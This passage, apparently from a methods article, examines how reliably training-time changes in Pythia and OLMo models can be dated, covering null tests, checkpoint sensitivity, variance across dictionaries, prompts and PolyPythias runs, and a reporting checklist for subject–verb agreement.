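| Pythia-160M | 512–1,600 | 0.005 | 370 |
| Pythia-1B | 512–1,600 | 0.005 | 283 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512–1,600 | 0.04 | 222 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000–28,000 | 0.12 | 399 |

None of the 200 shifts matched the real score in the two smaller Pythia models, which gives the smallest possible $p$, 1/201, or about 0.005. About 23 shifts matched it in OLMo.

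The test checks whether the six measures peak together, not whether the readout changed. A single measure keeps its peak however far it moves, so the result for OLMo doesn't show that its readout stayed still. Almost every resample gave the same window for OLMo, so a date can be stable under resampling and still fail the test for coincidence.

A low $p$ is also easier to get than it may seem, because all six measures come from the same dictionary and are likely to coincide to some extent. The reported $p$ also appears to apply to each window separately, although the selected window is the best of 24 overlapping ones. Comparing the selected window with the best window in each shifted version would correct for this. The correction matters most for Pythia-6.9B, where $p$ is 0.04 and nearly half of the resamples chose another window.

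The test does not measure how long the change lasted. The team decided in advance that each window would end at about 3.2 times the training step where it started, and windows could start only at a checkpoint. The boundaries at steps 512 and 1,600 follow from those choices.

### Sensitivity to the earliest checkpoints

The choice of checkpoints can create or remove a pattern. For example, 24% of features in the Pythia-1B readout dictionary faded after an early peak, but only 0.02% did when the dictionary was refitted without the checkpoints before step 256.

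The drop in the share of fading features comes from fitting the dictionary to different data, not from the shorter history cutting off early peaks. When He and colleagues kept the original dictionary and ignored its values before step 256, 25% of features still counted as fading. In the new dictionary, 91% of features peaked at the first checkpoint but never fell below half of that peak.

The choice of early checkpoints also affects comparisons between model families. OLMo-2-7B had few fading features, but the earliest checkpoint analyzed was at step 150. Its readout may have developed differently from Pythia's, or the same pattern may have appeared if the dictionary had been fitted with earlier checkpoints. Refitting without the first few checkpoints is a useful check for any crosscoder result about early training.

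### Dictionaries, prompts and training runs

Fitting a dictionary again with another seed shows how much the date depends on the dictionary, but it doesn't measure error from the parts of the experiment that weren't repeated. For the Pythia readouts, the shares of fading, persistent and late features agreed within about one percentage point across seeds. Changing the settings affected these shares far more. In Pythia-160M, with the dictionary's width held constant, the share of fading features was 46% at the weakest sparsity penalty and 7% at the strongest. The selected window varied less and was steps 512–1,600 for 20 of 21 dictionaries.

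The choice of prompts adds uncertainty to the date, which needs its own estimate. The 320 agreement prompts combine only 20 nouns with eight phrases, so they contain much less independent evidence than 320 unrelated sentences. A researcher can draw 20 nouns at random with replacement, keep all the prompts for each one, recompute the curve and apply the onset rule again. Repeating this many times gives a spread of dates. Resampling the phrases as well tests whether the result depends on them.

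Neither procedure measures how much the date varies between training runs. If $R$ runs have $D$ dictionaries each, and the prompts stay fixed, the standard error of the average date is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{dict}}^2}{R\,D}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{dict}}$ are the standard deviations between runs and between dictionaries for the same run. Suppose they are 0.5 and 0.2, in doublings of the training step. One run with three dictionaries then has a standard error of 0.51, and a hundred dictionaries reduce it only to 0.50. Three runs with one dictionary each reduce it to 0.31.

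### What repeated pretraining runs show

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine additional training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, there are ten per size, each with 154 checkpoints. Every seed changes both the starting weights and the way the text is shuffled into batches, so the differences between runs cannot be assigned to either one.

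The broad timing was similar across runs. Accuracy on the easier benchmarks began to improve around step 1,000 at every size. Probes for seven properties, such as parts of speech, also started to improve then and mostly levelled off around step 10,000. The accuracy curves are coarse around step 10,000 because the team measured accuracy at steps 3,000 and 13,000 but not in between.

The team also dated changes in the weights. They used a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of observations into states, to assign each checkpoint to one of five states using statistics such as the size of the weights. The table shows the average training step at which each transition occurred and the standard deviation across runs.

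| Model size | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, eight runs | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The deviation of zero at 160M means that every run changed state at the same checkpoint. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the true dates could still differ by almost 1,000 steps. At 410M, the standard deviation of the first transition is larger than its average, so the date from one run is a poor predictor of the date in another. These transitions are changes in weight statistics, and the spread in their dates need not match the spread for a skill such as agreement. The paper's text places the second and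 third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts these figures from its table.

The 410M row leaves out two runs whose loss spiked and whose accuracy dropped sharply. Excluding them makes sense for describing normal training, but a researcher who trained only one model could have gotten such a run without knowing it was unusual.

Runs with similar accuracy can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. If two runs would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. The team suspects the early peak arose because the models all began with the same wrong default answers. Average accuracy may therefore rise at the same step across runs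 even when the runs learn to answer a particular question at different steps.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* supports this with five runs of another model. Some examples varied more between runs than others, and their variability scores correlated at 0.80 when computed from different sets of three runs. Any two such sets share at least one run, which inflates the correlation. A spread measured on one task also may not apply to another.

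All the Pythia runs share a learning-rate schedule, whose initial rise ends at step 1,430, so agreement between them cannot show whether the schedule caused a change near that step. He et al. trained one small model with a shorter rise and found that the readout's timing did not change, but a single small run is only weak evidence against the schedule as the cause. PolyPythias has no repeated runs of Pythia-1B. The closest substitute is the second version of the Pythia suite, which EleutherAI trained on a deduplicated copy of the same text.

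### A checklist for a dated claim

The right-hand column applies the checklist to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, using He and colleagues' scores.

| What to report | Agreement in Pythia-1B |
|---|---|
| Scores at the checkpoints on either side of the change | 50% at step 512, 80% at step 1,000, 100% at step 2,000 |
| The onset rule, and the date under a second rule | Above chance after step 512 and by step 1,000; at least 90% after step 1,000 and by step 2,000 |
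| Whether the score is all-or-nothing | Yes, for each prompt; plot the logit difference as well |
| Whether the date is for the hidden state or the output | The output; a probe reads subject number with 97% accuracy at step 512 |
| Any null test, and what it randomises | None for agreement; the circular-shift test covers only the readout |
| The result without the earliest checkpoints | Unchanged, because each checkpoint has its own score |
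| Spread across dictionaries, prompts and training runs | No dictionary involved; 20 nouns to resample; spread between runs unknown |
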